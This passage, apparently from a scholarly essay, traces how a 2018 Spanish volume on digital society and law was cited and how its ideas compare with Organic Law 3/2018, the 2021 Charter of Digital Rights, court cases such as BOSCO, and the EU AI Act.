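They can still conflict over particular remedies. To weaken a dominant search engine, a competition authority might order it to share its records of what people search for. This would help rivals, but it would also give more companies access to those records. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires the largest search engines to share such data after anonymising anything personal. More thorough anonymisation may make the data less useful to competitors.

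## What Spanish law and scholarship took up, 2018 to 2026

A law book's influence can be seen in reviews, other scholars' footnotes and legislation. Legislation is the hardest to interpret, because a new law may resemble a professor's proposal even if no one in parliament had read the proposal.

A search of Spanish law journals found no review of *Sociedad digital y Derecho*, though one may exist. The closest thing to a public assessment was the Ministry of Economy and Enterprise's description of the volume as the first of its kind in Spain. But the state's own publisher issued the book, and a collective volume on robot law had already appeared in March 2018. The description is more plausible if it refers to the range of subjects.

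### Who cited the directors

Batuecas Caletrío's 2022 study is the clearest known case of another scholar working with the book itself. Batuecas Caletrío drew partly on Piñar Mañas's chapter for the study's account of digital identity. De la Quadra-Salcedo later cited his own chapter, but that does not show that other people read the book.

In his chapter on general principles in *Derecho de los Robots* ("Robot Law"), Moisés Barrio Andrés (2019) instead quoted the call for a return to principles from Piñar's lecture. This suited his subject because robot law had no finished code from which a judge could derive basic rules.

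Barrio then went further than Piñar and formulated principles for robots. The first, "indemnity", protects people against any harm a robot causes and applies from the robot's design through its use. Barrio based it on human dignity, which Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares inviolable. He did not think Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could provide this protection, because a purely ethical rule binds only the conscience, and the only consequences of breaking it are sin and possibly eternal damnation. Like Piñar's lecture, the principle leaves open who should pay for the harm.

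Barrio taught at Carlos III University, as did De la Quadra-Salcedo, and was a legal counsel at the Council of State, which De la Quadra-Salcedo had once headed. He may also have coordinated the 2018 volume, but this is unconfirmed, as the university's catalogue entry lists only the two directors, De la Quadra-Salcedo and Piñar Mañas. His citation is good evidence that a colleague found Piñar's argument useful, but weaker evidence that it had a wider readership.

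Barrio's own 2021 article on digital rights addresses the same questions as the book, but its four-page bibliography lists neither the book nor its directors. Pablo Lucas Murillo de la Cueva, then a Supreme Court judge, also addressed these questions in a 2024 paper on rights in the digital age and cited neither the book nor its directors.

Pere Simón Castellano came closest to Piñar's position without citing him. In *New Law, new guarantees* (2023), he argued that data protection, transparency and rights of access were not enough to protect people from algorithmic decisions. He looked for further support in dignity and the free development of personality. Like De la Quadra-Salcedo, he wanted the law to also address collective harm. He accepted co-regulation, in which organisations assess their own impact within a legal framework. His references include neither director of the 2018 volume,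 but they do include the German Constitutional Court's 1983 judgment on the census, which concerned personality and dignity, and a 2022 Spanish book on the free development of personality. The resemblance could therefore come from an older legal tradition rather than from the 2018 volume.

### Internet access and Organic Law 3/2018

The book is unlikely to have shaped Organic Law 3/2018, because the lower house passed the bill in October 2018 and De la Quadra-Salcedo's chapter dates from November. The law's digital rights are in Title X, which Barrio Andrés traces to a Socialist motion that the lower house approved on 7 April 2017, only ten days after the first meeting of the working group to which both of the book's directors belonged. The group's later discussions or Piñar's lecture might have affected the wording, but no known document shows that they did.

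Piñar had called for a new right to internet access on equal terms. Article 81 gives everyone a right to access regardless of their personal, social, economic or geographical circumstances, and guarantees that it will be affordable and of good quality. This is close to what he wanted, but the law classifies Article 81 as an ordinary provision, not an organic one. Parliament therefore did not treat access as a fundamental right, despite what the minister said at the book's launch three months later.

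Lucas Murillo de la Cueva (2024), in *Derechos y garantías en tiempos digitales*, pointed out that the right will mean little without infrastructure and investment. Article 97 requires the government to work with the regions on an access plan that includes places where the public can connect, and to report to parliament every year. A resident of a village without coverage can use these duties to put pressure on the government, but would probably struggle to get a court to order that the village be connected.

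Title X contains no general equivalent of Piñar's right not to be digital. Article 88 protects workers' rest by letting them disconnect outside working hours, but it does not give a village association the right to file its papers in person.

Barrio and Lucas Murillo de la Cueva both doubted how much the new catalogue added. Lucas Murillo observed that Article 79, under which constitutional rights apply on the internet, has few practical consequences because the Constitution already binds everyone there, though he thought the principle worth stating. In his view, most of the other articles spell out existing rights or principles, and several overlap with the GDPR, such as those on children's data, the right to be forgotten and moving one's data between services.

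Barrio Andrés was more sympathetic to a new generation of rights, but he thought adapting existing ones would be enough in most cases. His exceptions included universal internet access and cybersecurity, which he wanted in the Constitution. He also complained that parliament had added Title X rather hastily and that many of its rights were only declarations of policy. He argued that a right is worth as much as its guarantees, and therefore proposed specialised courts for digital cases, perhaps a single national one. Spain's regional courts had sometimes reached inconsistent results when they reviewed the data protection agency's decisions, and a national court later produced a more uniform body of law.

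His proposal addresses a weakness that adding more rights would not fix. But a specialised court can enforce only what the legislation requires. If Article 81 does not specify how fast a connection must be or who pays for it, expert judges will have the same difficulty as other judges.

### The Charter of Digital Rights

The best-documented link between the directors and later policy is the working group of 2017. In his explanation of the Charter of Digital Rights, which the government published in July 2021, Barrio Andrés cites a 2018 report by the expert group on citizens' digital rights, evidently the same group. He cites the report for the view that the Constitution allows judges and legislators to interpret rights progressively as circumstances change.

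The experts who prepared the Charter, including Barrio and De la Quadra-Salcedo, began work in June 2020. It is unclear whether Piñar took part. In their report, the experts stressed the "adjectival nature" of the digital, which resembles Piñar's comparison with grammar. This resemblance is more specific than a shared belief in dignity. The experts could have picked up the image through the 2017 group or thought of it themselves, since it is simple.

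The Charter includes a right to identity in the digital environment, the subject of Piñar's chapter, and a right not to be located and profiled, which bears on his argument about profiles. On AI, the Charter calls for non-discrimination in decisions and in the use of data. People may also ask for human supervision and intervention, and challenge AI decisions that affect them or their property. Piñar had proposed no framework for such decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR already provided for human intervention in many of them, so the GDPR is the more likely model for this part.

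The Charter calls on public bodies to provide physical alternatives, on equal terms, for people who cannot or do not want to use digital means. This resembles Piñar's right not to be digital, but it excludes people whom the law already obliges to go online, so it does not change the duties in Law 39/2015 that Piñar had criticised.

None of this binds anyone directly. Lucas Murillo de la Cueva explained that the Charter could not create fundamental rights and did not try to, but he expected it to help interpret existing law and encourage new bills. Barrio admitted that the decision not to draft a bill had disappointed quite a few specialists. The Charter did have some effect on legislation. Article 23 of Law 15/2022, on equal treatment, refers to it by name and requires public bodies to favour mechanisms that reduce bias and increase transparency in their algorithms, where technically feasible.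 An explicit reference is much better evidence of influence than similar wording, and no comparable reference to the 2018 book has been found.

### General principles in court

A dispute over a political party's Twitter account shows how Piñar's reliance on general principles can work in practice. On 27 January 2021, the day before the Catalan election campaign began, the far-right party Vox claimed on Twitter that residents of Maghrebi origin were responsible for 93% of crime complaints in Catalonia. Twitter restricted the party's account for eight days under its rules against inciting hatred. Vox asked the Central Electoral Board to restore the account.

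The election statute's neutrality rule covers private broadcasters, but the board did not consider Twitter one. In February 2022, the Supreme Court relied instead on the statute's principles of transparency, objectivity and equality. These allowed the board to check whether Twitter had a contractual basis and a legitimate purpose, and whether it had acted irrationally or discriminated against a candidate. Vox lost, but the court also expressed dissatisfaction that the law contained so little on the networks' "censoring power".

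The principles let the board act before parliament had written a rule for social networks, as Piñar would have hoped, but they gave the parties little advance guidance. The court remarked that Twitter could have heard Vox before restricting the account, and a specific rule could have settled whether it had to. Lucas Murillo de la Cueva accepted that principles leave the solution uncertain, but thought that law had always worked this way when existing rules no longer fit society.

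### Algorithms as regulations

Andrés Boix Palop, an administrative lawyer in Valencia, made a more definite proposal for public bodies. He argued in 2020 that an algorithm which in practice predetermines an administrative decision functions as a regulation, a general rule that an authority issues under a statute. Boix Palop (2026) restated this thesis in *De McDonald's a Google y de Google a la inteligencia artificial*, a seminar paper he prepared with the help of generative AI. He argued there that such an algorithm need not be a regulation in form, but that the public should have equivalent safeguards: publication, procedural guarantees, and the chance to examine and challenge it.

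This gives an official much clearer instructions than Piñar's general principles do. If a statute grants a discount to all pensioners and the program omits one kind of pension, proportionality or equality may help each pensioner who appeals a refusal. If the authority had to publish the program as it publishes a regulation, someone could find the mistake before the first refusal, and a successful challenge to the program would correct every case at once.

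Spain's BOSCO program determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, and its results did not always seem to match the rules. For years the authorities and lower courts refused access to its source code, citing intellectual property and security. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court recognised the need for access and treated algorithmic transparency as part of a democratic state under the rule of law. Boix Palop welcomed the judgment as support for his view that no public rule should be secret, even one written in a programming language. The court relied partly on broad principles, so the case also supports Piñar, although a duty to publish the code from the start would have avoided years of litigation.

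Other administrative lawyers, among them Alejandro Huergo Lora, prefer to treat these systems as auxiliary tools or as part of an automated administrative act. Boix Palop replies that calling a program an internal tool makes secrecy easier. His argument is strongest for a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed rules to many people. It is harder to apply to a system that learns from data, because the source code does not explain the system's behaviour. For such a system, he would also require information on the data, tests and errors. An authority that updates the system every week could hardly repeat the full procedure for making a regulation, so it would need a faster form of the safeguards.

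### Binding duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 turned some of the Charter's aims into enforceable duties. It bans certain practices and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in essential public services, policing, migration and justice. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must in many cases assess the effects on fundamental rights before using these systems. This is the closest equivalent to the inclusion assessment Piñar wanted, although his was about people with disabilities and covered technology in general. A Spanish lecture is an unlikely source for the Act's methods, which come largely from European product safety law.

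The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems in areas such as public services and policing. The dates in the original text are therefore not enough to determine which of these duties were in force in December 2026.

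For public bodies, Boix Palop considers the Act an advance but insufficient, because the EU designed it mainly to regulate a market. Article 13 requires developers to give a system's users enough information to operate it properly. When a benefits office uses a system, that user is the office. The claimant has a separate right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, but an explanation does not always allow her or a court to check whether the program applies the law correctly.
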